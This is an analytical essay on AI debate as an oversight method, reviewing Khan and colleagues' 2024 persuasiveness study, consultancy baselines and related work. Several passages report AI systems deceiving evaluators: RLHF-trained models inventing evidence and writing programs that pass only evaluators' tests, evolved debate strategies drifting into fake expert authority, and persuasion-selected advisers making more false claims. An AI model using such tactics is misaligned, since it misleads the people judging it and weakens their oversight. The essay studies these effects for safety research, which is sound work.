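*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is an upper bound. The derivation assumes that the drafts are all different. If a model can give only two answers, each half the time, choosing the better one can at most double its probability, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, however many samples we draw. The formula's value keeps growing with the number of samples. A debater is very unlikely to write the same 100-word argument twice, so in debate the bound should be close to the true value.

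The 1.8 nats is measured from the debater's output at the higher temperature and after the length filter, which already differs a little from the plain debater's output. The bound also applies to a single argument, so the total for one debater over three rounds is at most about 5.5 nats.

The factor N × u^(N−1) is never larger than N, so best-of-16 can make any kind of argument at most 16 times as common. If a debater uses a misleading trick in one draft out of 10,000, the trick will appear in at most 16 of every 10,000 selected arguments, even if the preference model chooses it every time. Best-of-16 can make a debater use the better arguments in its usual range more often, but it cannot make a very rare trick common.

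The formula also suggests why each extra draft helps less than the last. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a simple model in which response quality follows a bell curve. In that model, the average improvement from any selection method is at most √(2K) standard deviations, where K is the KL divergence. Doubling the number of drafts from 16 to 32 raises this limit by only about 17%, from 1.9 to 2.2 standard deviations. We should therefore expect slow gains in this range even with a perfect scoring model.

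Strong selection can exploit a scoring model's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large scoring model in place of human judgment and trained smaller models to imitate it. When they used a small model to select responses from more and more samples, the large model's score for the selected responses first rose and then fell. They fitted this curve using up to 1,000 samples per response (about 6 nats), then tested it with 60,000 (about 10 nats). The selection in Khan and colleagues' study, at 1.8 nats per argument, covers only the beginning of that range.

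### Is selection a fair substitute for training?

Training on debates, as Irving and colleagues proposed, would use reinforcement learning (RL). The model would debate many times, and after each batch an algorithm would make it more likely to argue in the ways that won. Best-of-N selection leaves the model unchanged. When the paper appeared on LessWrong, a forum widely read in AI safety, the researchers and their readers argued about how much this difference matters.

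One reader was surprised that making debaters "more persuasive" involved no training against the judge. The reader had expected something like a generative adversarial network, in which one model is trained to fool a second using the second model's gradient, which measures how each small change would affect its verdict. The reader argued that the result would generalise much less far because selection happened only during the debate, but granted that a human judge has no gradient to use.

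One person replied that best-of-N is a very good approximation of RL. Dan Valentine, one of the paper's authors, made the more limited claim that best-of-N with the judge as preference model is a reasonable approximation of moderate amounts of RL. He agreed that actual training would apply much more pressure and produce a wider range of ratings. The reader still considered the optimisation weak.

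Valentine's position has good theoretical support. Developers often run RL with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its score, and best-of-N does much the same. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under strong assumptions, the two become equivalent in the limit. In numerical trials with more than 1,000 possible outputs, the distributions differed by at most 0.01 nats when both methods had the same KL budget.

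The experiments by Gao and colleagues also give some support. When RL and best-of-N reached the same score from the small model, they got fairly similar scores from the large one. If this carries over to debate, best-of-N should reveal at least some of the ways training against an imperfect judge goes wrong.

However, the theoretical result compares the methods at equal distance from the original model, and in practice RL usually moves much further from it, because each update starts from a model that earlier updates have already changed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while for best-of-N it grows only with the logarithm of N. They warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, because RL can change a model in ways that don't affect its score. So we cannot convert 1.8 nats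 into a number of training steps.

Estimates of how many samples would match RL vary widely by task. In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025), models wrote code that draws pictures. By extrapolation, the model before RL would have needed about a million samples to match what RL achieved within 1,000 steps. Earlier work on mathematics estimated between 100 and 1,000 samples. These studies judged best-of-N by the sample with the highest true score, which is generous because a preference model may fail to pick that sample. Nobody has made this comparison for the debaters of 2024, but even the lowest of these estimates is well above 16.

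Best-of-N picks each argument separately, with a dummy line in place of the opponent's reply, whereas RL would reward a debater for the judge's final verdict, after a real opponent had responded. A debater could then learn to hold back a quotation until the last round, or to avoid claims that the opponent can refute. It could also learn to exploit a weakness of the judge that it would almost never find by chance, because RL has no equivalent of the 16-fold limit. Valentine's "moderate amounts" therefore seems fair for skill at writing a convincing argument, but much less so for skill at answering an opponent.

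## The 2024 result: judges did better with more persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues then tested whether the more persuasive of their 20 rated debaters were also more useful to a judge. Each debater argued against a copy of itself on 400 questions that the tournament had not used. GPT-4-Turbo judged these roughly 8,000 debates and picked the correct answer more often when the debaters had higher aggregate ratings. The researchers describe the correlation as strong.

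### How accuracy rose with the rating

The tournament's results on 291 other questions fit this. Debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher aggregate ratings, a relationship that the definitions of the two measures don't guarantee.

The study's main comparisons used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 as the debater. When it debated a copy of itself, the judge was right 75.6% of the time. Under the Elo formula, that corresponds to an advantage of about 196 points for the debater arguing for the correct answer.

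With 400 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. This is too large to distinguish similar debaters, such as best-of-8 and best-of-16, so the evidence for the trend comes from the whole range of debaters, which was wide. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the rating gaps along a chain of five tournament matches add up to about 400 points between plain GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16. A gap of that size predicts that the higher-rated debater would win 91% of their debates.

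Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo then judged the same debates, and their accuracy also rose with the rating. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge at every level of persuasiveness. Its judgments also produced the widest spread in the debaters' ratings. The chain that adds up to 400 points with GPT-4-Turbo as judge adds up to about 300 with Claude 2.1 and 185 with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The agreement between judges is important because GPT-4-Turbo had also scored the drafts in best-of-N selection. If selection had only found arguments that suited GPT-4-Turbo, the other two judges probably would not have become more accurate. However, all three judges are language models with similar training and may share some weaknesses, so the other two are not fully independent checks.

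A judge may also favour text written by its own model, a bias that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes as relevant to debate. This cannot affect accuracy in self-play, where the same model writes both sides, but it could distort the ratings. Khan and colleagues found no clear sign of it. Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 ranked fourth when GPT-4-Turbo judged the tournament and seventh when Claude 2.1 judged it.

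I think the mix of debaters is a bigger problem.

With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the five versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo took the bottom five places, and versions of GPT-4-Turbo took the top three. Much of the trend therefore comes from comparing better models with worse ones. That is the right comparison for testing whether debate will keep working as models improve, but it is less helpful for predicting what happens when a developer optimises a single model to win.

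The best evidence for that purpose is an analysis that left out GPT-3.5-Turbo and all debaters that used critiques. The remaining debaters were versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo that differed only in the model and the number of drafts, and judges were still more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But the analysis covers at most nine debaters from two models.

Khan and colleagues also replaced GPT-4-Turbo as the preference model with GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Accuracy in self-play fell, and its link with the ratings weakened. However, they reused the old ratings instead of running a new tournament. If GPT-4-Base selected less persuasive arguments, those ratings were too high for these debaters, and the lower accuracy fits the trend. Alternatively, the gain may depend partly on selecting arguments with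 the judge's own preferences. Training on debates would normally do that anyway, because the judge's verdict would be the reward.

The researchers call the trend only "weak evidence" that debate would produce truthful information if debaters played optimally, which is the case Irving and colleagues had in mind. Their debaters were far from optimal, and although judges' accuracy rose across a range of 400 rating points, it could level off or fall with stronger debaters.

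### The headline scores

The study's abstract focuses more on a different set of results, which compare debate with other ways of informing the judge. All debaters and consultants in this comparison use GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (GPT-4-Turbo) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | not measured |

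For the language-model judge, debate closed about 60% of the gap between answering with no help and answering with the story. Debate also beat consultancy on the 47 questions that the human judges saw and on the larger set of 400.

The human scores for debate and consultancy come from 953 judgments by 21 people. Each judge took part in two versions of the experiment, one where they read a finished transcript and one where they could question the debaters or the consultant between rounds. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both versions (p = 0.001 with finished transcripts and p = 0.048 with questions). Being able to ask questions made no difference to accuracy in debate, which surprised the researchers because judges can use questions to steer the debaters towards whatever is still unclear.

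These scores are good evidence that an opponent helps, but they do not test whether persuasive debaters help more than unpersuasive ones, because persuasiveness is the same throughout the table. The judge's score might have risen just as much, from 48% to 76%, with a much less persuasive debater.

In a small replication, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran the published code with GPT-4 Turbo in every role and no best-of-N selection. On 40 questions, the judge got 16 right with no help, 33 after a debate and 34 with the story, which confirms that debate helps. The judge's 82.5% accuracy with these plain debaters was higher than the 75.6% reached with best-of-16 debaters in the original study. But with so few questions, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so the result neither supports nor contradicts the trend that judges are more accurate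 with more persuasive debaters.

### Weaker debaters with human judges

It is harder to say whether the trend holds for human judges. The debater in the main human experiment was rated 141. Khan and colleagues then tested two lower-rated debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 (rated −60). They collected 519 human judgments on 32 questions, in both debates and consultancies.

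Judges were less accurate with each of these debaters than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models, where accuracy after reading a finished debate ranged from 86% to 92%. When announcing the paper, the researchers concluded that the link between persuasiveness and accuracy seems to hold for people too.

The details fit this pattern less well. Judges were almost equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, although those debaters are 139 points apart, which predicts a 69% win rate for the stronger one. Accuracy dropped more between the main debater and Claude 2.1, although they are only 62 points apart, which predicts a 59% win rate.

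Khan and colleagues favour the explanation that people and language models find different things persuasive. The two weaker models may be about equally persuasive to people, in which case the results would fit the trend. The consultancies partly support this, since both models were much less persuasive there than GPT-4-Turbo. To test the idea properly, the researchers would have needed ratings based on human verdicts in matches between different debaters. The human experiments they describe did not include such matches.

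The experiments also used different questions, because people remember stories and each experiment needed new stories. The 32 questions for the weaker debaters may have been harder than the 47 in the main experiment. Even with GPT-4 models on both sides, accuracy varied by six points between experiments.

The earlier experiments also show no rise in judge accuracy within the GPT-4 family. They started with GPT-4 and no selection, then used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-4, critiques, or both. Judge accuracy was 88% in the final experiment, which used the most heavily optimised debater, and at least one debater with less selection did better. This is poor evidence against the trend, because the researchers were also changing the prompts, word limits and questions between experiments. For human judges, the remaining evidence is a comparison between one strong model and two weaker ones.

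### The dispute over the title

Readers on LessWrong objected mainly to how the paper described its results. The original abstract said debate "consistently helps" non-experts answer questions, but didn't name the dataset. One reader wanted the abstract to mention QuALITY and to explain that the debaters had extra information but were otherwise no more capable than the judge. This reader had heard of failures on other tasks and thought the researchers had found a case where debate works, which is weaker evidence than choosing a task in advance and succeeding on it.

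Valentine largely agreed. The team had spent a few weeks on other tasks, without success, before moving to QuALITY. He did not think those failures were strong evidence against debate, but he acknowledged that the team had tested the link between ratings and accuracy only on QuALITY. He said he would like to see someone test it on other datasets, and he promised to revise the abstract. The abstract in the conference proceedings still has the old wording, but in the version that Khan and colleagues last revised on 25 July 2024, the key sentence begins "On the QuALITY comprehension task".

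The title did not change. A second reader had complained that "Leads to More Truthful Answers" sounds like a general law, and that "led" would have been accurate. This reader worried that people in AI governance would see only the title and conclude that making AI systems more persuasive is good for truth. The reader who had criticised the abstract defended the title, saying that titles have to be short and often express an idea the paper only partly supports.

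Later descriptions of the study suggest that the worry was reasonable. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* presents the claim that optimising for persuasiveness helps a judge identify the truth as the field's central finding, and does not limit it to one dataset. Fleming writes that the debaters were fine-tuned to become more persuasive, but the tournament involved no training.

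The word "persuasive" also confused a reader who had expected the debaters to be trained against the judge. Valentine replied that it means a higher win rate, as it would in any debate. This is a fair definition, but a judge's verdict may also reflect its prior beliefs or the design of the experiment. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* therefore kept the win rate and added a separate assessment of the arguments by a language model.

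### Selecting for persuasion or for truth

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also used QuALITY, but made a more direct comparison. A developer who wants an accurate judge and has an answer key could select debaters for accuracy instead of persuasiveness. The study tested which kind of selection works better on new questions.

The researchers left the models unchanged and evolved the instructions for how to argue. They began with 35 short strategies in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, the strategies competed in a tournament, the researchers removed the worse half of each family, and a language model wrote new strategies based on the survivors. Because each generation builds on the last, the effects of selection can accumulate, which best-of-N selection does not allow.

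The persuasion version rated each strategy on winning debates. The truth version rated strategies in pairs, based on how often the judge chose the correct answer after their debate, so it could reward a debater for conceding when its answer was wrong.

The debaters, the judge and the model that wrote new strategies all came from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. The researchers used three sizes, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They selected strategies on 3, 5, 10 or 100 training questions and tested the 15 best strategies on the same number of new questions. The main outcome was the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the training questions minus accuracy on the test questions. The table gives it in percentage points.

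| Questions | 7B, persuasion | 7B, truth | 32B, persuasion | 32B, truth | 72B, persuasion | 72B, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 3.3 | −7.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 | 4.7 | −1.9 | 0.0 | −2.3 | −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 2.5 | −0.7 | 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.9 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

Persuasion had the lower gap, which the researchers count as better, in 10 of the 12 conditions. In *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, a bachelor's thesis on the same experiments, Reedi reports that the advantage was statistically significant in eight.

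The largest difference, 13.9 points, comes from the smallest model and only three questions. Each question accounts for 33 percentage points of accuracy, so the result depends heavily on which questions the researchers drew. The confidence intervals do not cover this because the researchers resampled the strategies, not the questions. With 100 questions, the two methods differ by about three points at most, and truth has the lower gap for the 32B model.

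A small gap also doesn't mean that the judge was accurate, since strategies that left it guessing on both sets of questions would have a gap of zero. The paper makes a more modest claim about accuracy, that selecting for truth often led to higher accuracy on the training questions, while selecting for persuasion frequently matched or beat it on the test questions. The accuracies Reedi plots come from the three-question condition, so this claim needs a larger test.

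The study also looked for the trend that Khan and colleagues found. Among the strategies evolved for persuasion, the correlation between rating and test accuracy was 0.892. This is limited support for the trend, because it comes from the 7B model and only ten questions. It also includes "inept" strategies, which the researchers kept bad by eliminating the best ones in each generation. A cluster of very poor debaters can produce a high correlation even if rating and accuracy are unrelated among the competent ones.

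Another doubt is whether the accuracy figures all measure accuracy. Reedi writes that the final evaluation produced "win rates for persuasion tasks and accuracy scores for truth-seeking tasks". If the persuasion figures are win rates, the correlation only shows that highly rated strategies tend to win, and the small gaps are little evidence about accuracy. But the thesis elsewhere defines the gap as a difference in accuracy, so this may just be loose wording.

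The evolved strategies are less reassuring than the correlation. In a run with the 7B model and 100 questions, rationality strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deception strategies overtook them in the last two. The deception strategies had started from instructions such as "You lie" and "You invent data". By the end, they had become instructions to pose as the leading authority on the topic and claim broad agreement among experts, even though the debate was about the plot of a short story.

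This study's published prompts include no tool for checking quotations, and the judge is asked only which point of view "seems right". A debater could therefore invent evidence at little risk, whereas in the 2024 experiments the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Two generations of one run are weak evidence, but they give some reason to doubt that the 2024 trend would hold under stronger selection without that check. The researchers advise against selecting for persuasion alone, because it can encourage deception.

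## The opposite result for a single adviser

Khan and colleagues also selected for persuasiveness in consultants, which argue alone, using the same kinds of models and methods, and the judge became less accurate. The contrast with debate suggests that persuasiveness helps the judge only when an opponent argues back. But this evidence is somewhat weakened because part of the drop in accuracy follows from how persuasiveness and accuracy are defined for a single adviser.

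### More persuasive consultants, less accurate judges

GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, and each consultant argued for both the correct and the incorrect answer. As the researchers increased the number of drafts per argument, consultants with the incorrect answer gained more than those with the correct one, and judge accuracy fell. In a larger set of consultants, some of which used critiques, accuracy also fell as win rates (the share of verdicts in the consultant's favour) rose.

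Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF is part of the reason. It leaves models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones, so the incorrect side has more room to improve. Selection also lets a model try deceptive approaches it might not use in a single draft. This can't be the whole explanation, because the debaters came from the same models and in debate the correct side gained more.

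With best-of-16 consultants, the language-model judge scored 54% and people scored 78%. This means the model believed correct consultants only 8 percentage points more often than incorrect ones, while people believed them 56 points more often. However, the researchers selected these people by training 30 and keeping the 21 who agreed best with the others and gave the best explanations.

Stronger judge models were much more accurate in debate but barely more accurate in consultancy. When Khan and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo several times on each transcript and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose by four points in debate and fell by up to half a point in consultancy. Voting cancels out random errors, so most of the judge's errors in consultancy were probably consistent across runs.

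The researchers also investigated every wrong verdict by a human judge, reading the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story. A wrong verdict could have several causes, and these were the most common ones in consultancy:

- In 74% of wrong verdicts, the judge had failed to draw out the key evidence from a consultant with the incorrect answer.
- In 14%, the judge went along with an incorrect consultant who had no plausible evidence.
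- In 13%, a consultant with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations.
- In 11%, the judge had misread something or overlooked important evidence.

Judges often asked the consultant for contrary evidence. When none appeared, they could not tell whether the consultant was honest and had none to give or was hiding it. In debate, the most common problem was that the debater with the correct answer used evidence poorly, which contributed to 67% of the wrong verdicts. Michael and colleagues had found the same two problems with human consultants and debaters.

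### How much of the fall is arithmetic

Write c for the share of correct consultants that the judge believes and i for the share of incorrect ones. The consultant's win rate W and the judge's accuracy are then:

W = (c + i)/2

accuracy = (c + 1 − i)/2

Accuracy therefore falls exactly when i rises more than c does, so the larger gains by incorrect consultants and the drop in accuracy are the same finding.

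Combining the two formulas gives accuracy = c + 0.5 − W. Since c cannot exceed 1, accuracy cannot exceed 1.5 − W, and this limits the judge whenever W is above one half. If the judge believes consultants 90% of the time, its accuracy is at most 60%, however cleverly it chooses the few that it rejects. Three invented judges show how the limit tightens:

| Correct consultants believed | Incorrect consultants believed | Win rate | Judge accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
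|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| 90% | 60% | 75% | 65% | 75% |
| 95% | 85% | 90% | 55% | 60% |

The results for the judge in the 2024 experiment were close to the last row. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael called the judge "way too exploitable by consultancy" because it believed the consultant about 90% of the time. With an accuracy of 54%, that would mean it believed roughly 94% of correct consultants and 86% of incorrect ones.

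A judge this trusting makes the decline steeper. Once it believes nearly all the consultants arguing for the correct answer, a higher win rate can come only from those arguing for the incorrect one, so each extra point of win rate lowers accuracy by about a point. This pattern would appear even if selection improved both kinds of argument equally. The fitted line in Khan and colleagues' plot of accuracy against win rate also includes an added point, 50% accuracy at a 100% win rate, which is true by definition rather than measured.

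However, a judge can believe both correct and incorrect consultants more often without becoming less accurate. If a judge went from believing 65% of correct consultants and 55% of incorrect ones to believing 95% and 85%, its accuracy would stay at 55%. Accuracy drops only if the judge also becomes worse at telling the two kinds of consultant apart, as the judge in the experiment did.

Debate between two copies of the same model has no such limit. The judge has to reject one copy each time, so the win rate is always 50% and accuracy can be anything from 0% to 100%. The contrast between the two trends is therefore partly a matter of definition, but it is also a real advantage of debate. Training a consultant to win approval pushes its win rate towards 100%, and at that point the judge's verdict is no evidence of whether the answer is correct.

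Another experiment by Khan and colleagues suggests that the judge's trust partly explains the low score. They extended consultancies with best-of-16 consultants to as many as six rounds, with a language model asking the questions. Over the extra rounds, the judge became less willing to believe either kind of consultant, and its accuracy rose. The researchers suspect that asking more questions made the judge less deferential. Michael and colleagues later trained a calibrated judge and added other versions of consultancy.

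The limit matters much less for the human judges. Their 78% accuracy means that they believed consultants at most 72% of the time. In Michael and colleagues' study, replacing GPT-4 with more skilled human consultants raised the share of correct consultants that people believed from 74% to about 88%, and the share of incorrect ones from 13% to 40%. Accuracy fell to 74%, well below the 86% limit for consultants believed that often, so the limit did not force the fall, which may be due to chance.

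### The objection to assigned answers

Consultancy may also be too weak a baseline for debate, so beating it may not mean much. A real assistant picks its own answer, and a user who knows it is usually right has good reason to trust it.

Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time and its user, like the model judge above, believes 94% of its correct answers and 86% of its incorrect ones. The user ends up with the correct answer 86% of the time, compared with the judge's 54%. But a user who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time, so the user's own judgment slightly lowers accuracy.

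Michael and colleagues reply that they meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. RLHF may already produce some unintended dishonesty, such as telling users what they want to hear, and consultancy makes that dishonesty explicit. They chose the even split so that the judge would start from 50/50 odds, as in debate.

This reply is convincing for questions about training, which depend on how much more approval a correct answer earns than an incorrect one. That difference, c − i, does not change with how often the model is right. It was 8 points for the judge in the 2024 experiment, which is a weak incentive to be correct. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that researchers should measure this kind of difference directly instead of comparing judge accuracy with a consultancy baseline. It proposes the "agent score difference", the score an agent earns when arguing for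 the true answer minus its score when arguing for the false one. If the score is whether the judge believes the agent, this difference equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so the two measures rank consultants identically.

The reply assumes that a model trained for approval would start defending wrong answers. The 2024 experiment could not test this because the researchers chose which answers the model defended. *Open consultancy*, a post on LessWrong, discusses letting the consultant choose its own side. In an online discussion of Kenton and colleagues' paper, one commenter wanted to train a consultant to be as convincing as possible, let it choose its answers, and see whether it eventually argues for ones it thinks are wrong.

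### Learning to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) came closest to such an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with ordinary RLHF and never told the models to deceive anyone. One model answered two-option QuALITY questions and wrote an argument for each answer. The other wrote programs to solve coding problems.

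For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated human verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected, and the other imitated user preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' responses. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people checking programs tended to write only a few simple tests.

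The researchers then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, who had three minutes per question and could consult the story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups evaluated outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Incorrect outputs approved |
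|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on the same task | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

After training, the outputs were correct barely more often, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. The last column covers only the questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had guessed between the two answers.

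Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, it invented more convincing evidence, picked misleading passages from the story and kept to one line of argument. The programming model's incorrect programs became harder to read but could pass every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. This suggests the imperfect reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

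The models were small and the evaluators were short of time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. But the models chose their own answers, so the objection to assigned answers doesn't apply. The evaluators could even look at the story, unlike judges in the hidden-text setting.

Selecting for persuasion can also affect what a persuader says. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to change the political views of 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation of up to ten turns. To make some models more persuasive, the researchers used best-of-N selection. They trained a scoring model on earlier conversations with real people to predict changes of opinion, then sent the highest-scoring of 12 or 20 candidate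 replies at each turn.

For open models that the researchers had given only basic conversational training, this selection increased the average change of opinion by 2.3 percentage points, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. Other ways of increasing persuasion came with larger drops in accuracy. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions 3.5 points more than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers estimated that under the most persuasive combination of conditions, about 30% of claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. They checked 466,769 claims with a language model that could search the web. On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

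The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. The most successful instruction was to provide many facts and much evidence, and models that made more claims also tended to make more false ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The study also had no correct answers to compare political opinions against, so it cannot show whether people moved towards the truth. It shows that choosing the most persuasive replies can make a single adviser less accurate even when nobody rewards inaccuracy.

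Consultants are also likely to be much more persuasive now than in 2023, when GPT-4 was bad at lying. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, on social and political issues.

### Whether truth keeps an edge

A lone adviser would be less dangerous if people found true claims easier to believe than false ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether they do. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers assigned the adviser's answers. In the first four conversations, the adviser was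 always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

The first experiment used GPT-4.5 as the adviser, and the final question was chosen to be one the participant was unsure about. The adviser persuaded 76% of participants when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants' accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% afterwards. The adviser's overall success rate was 79%, so by the formula above accuracy could have been as high as 71%. Participants were far below that limit because they could not tell good advice from bad.

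Participants also failed to notice that an adviser was unreliable unless they were told the correct answers. When they learned the answer after each conversation, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of them in the fifth, compared with 95% for one that had always been right. In the second experiment they did not learn the answers, and the figures were 89% and 90%. The second experiment is closer to the situation debate is meant for, in which nobody can look up the correct answer.

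Jones and colleagues did find an advantage for the truth when they combined the conversations in which the adviser's record could not distort the comparison. Language models persuaded 81% of people when arguing for the correct answer and 71% when arguing for the incorrect one. The advantage was about one percentage point for participants who were 50% confident in their initial answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident, mainly because people who were confident and correct were harder to mislead.

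Part of the advantage may exist because GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded when it had to defend a false answer, as the debaters of 2024 did. Without the conversations where the adviser conceded, the overall advantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.053), although the link with confidence remained. GPT-5, the adviser in the fourth experiment, never conceded in 702 conversations.

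The fourth experiment also used human advisers, who persuaded 65% of people when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. Jones and colleagues note that this fits Khan and colleagues' consultancy result, since the more persuasive adviser, GPT-5, had the smaller truth advantage. But the difference between the two advantages was not statistically significant, and the human advisers often knew little about the questions.

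A judge who has never seen the story resembles a participant with low confidence, for whom the truth had almost no advantage. Khan and colleagues' human judges should therefore have had close to 50% accuracy in consultancy, but they reached 78%. They had been trained and could rely on verified quotations, whereas participants in the 2026 study had only the adviser's word and no reward for accuracy. So people can get useful information from a single unreliable adviser, at least when they are careful and can check some of the evidence.

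## Why the correct side might gain more

When Khan and colleagues selected arguments for persuasiveness, both sides of a debate improved, but the side with the correct answer improved more. In consultancy, the incorrect side improved more, even though the same kinds of language models wrote the arguments. A simple model of selection shows the conditions under which each result would occur.

### A toy model

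This model is only an illustration and uses invented numbers. Suppose that every draft of an argument has a certain strength, and that the strengths on each side of a question follow a bell curve. The average draft for the correct answer is 0.5 points stronger than the average draft for the incorrect one. The best of 16 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 raises each side by 1.77 times its own spread:

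lead after selection = 0.5 + 1.77 × (spread of correct drafts − spread of incorrect drafts)

The table shows three cases. The last two columns give the approximate accuracy of a judge who always picks the stronger argument.

| Spread, correct side | Spread, incorrect side | Lead with one draft | Lead with best-of-16 | Accuracy with one draft | Accuracy with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 64% | 75% |
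| 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 63% | 85% |
| 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 | −0.03 | 62% | 50% |

If both sides' drafts vary equally, both sides gain the same amount and the lead stays at 0.5. If the correct side's drafts vary slightly more, the lead grows to 0.85. If the incorrect side's drafts vary more, best-of-16 removes the lead, and best-of-32 would put the incorrect side ahead. So the lead grows only if the correct side has more unusually strong arguments left to find, even when its average argument is already better.

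Accuracy rises in the first row even though the lead does not. The best of 16 drafts varies much less in quality than a single draft, so the correct side less often loses a debate because of one bad argument. This would help less if the judge also made random errors. Still, some of the growth in the correct side's advantage in 2024 may have come from more consistent arguments on both sides.

Khan and colleagues' data seem to match the third row. The probabilities that the preference model gave to the best and worst of a debater's 16 drafts differed much more for debaters with the incorrect answer. In the toy model, this would shrink the correct side's lead. That fits the consultancy results, but in debate the correct side gained more.

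One possible explanation is that probabilities are a misleading scale near 100%. The two drafts about Corrigan and Gorb scored 99.98% and 95.4%, less than five percentage points apart, but the odds differ by a factor of about 300. The odds at 80% are only six times the odds at 40%. If drafts for the correct answer tend to score near the top of the scale, large differences in strength between them will look small.

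The difference between the best and worst drafts also depends on the bad ones, which best-of-N selection discards. Khan and colleagues suggest that the incorrect side has a variety of poor arguments to choose from. A long tail of weak drafts increases that difference without adding any strong drafts to select.

The dummy opponent may matter too, because a misleading draft can become much less persuasive once a real opponent has presented the other side. In consultancy there is no opponent, so the incorrect side would keep its whole gain.

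### Evidence that the judge can check

Debaters can claim anything, but their quotes must come from the story. If the story supports the correct answer in more places, searching harder will turn up more evidence for the correct answer than for the incorrect one.

Khan and colleagues tested the value of quotations by letting GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 use only quotations, only arguments, or both. In debate and in consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone, much less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. Arguments therefore help the incorrect side more than the correct side, which fits Parrish and colleagues' finding that crowdworkers did best with extracts and no arguments. Khan and colleagues still used quotations and arguments together in their main experiments because people find that more natural to read.

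In another test, the researchers relabelled one debater's verified quotations as unverified. With the final version of the judge's prompt, accuracy was high when they did this to the incorrect debater and low when they did it to the correct one. With an earlier prompt, the labels had not affected the judge's decisions. Of 16 human judges who completed a survey, 81% said they mostly relied on quotations to decide.

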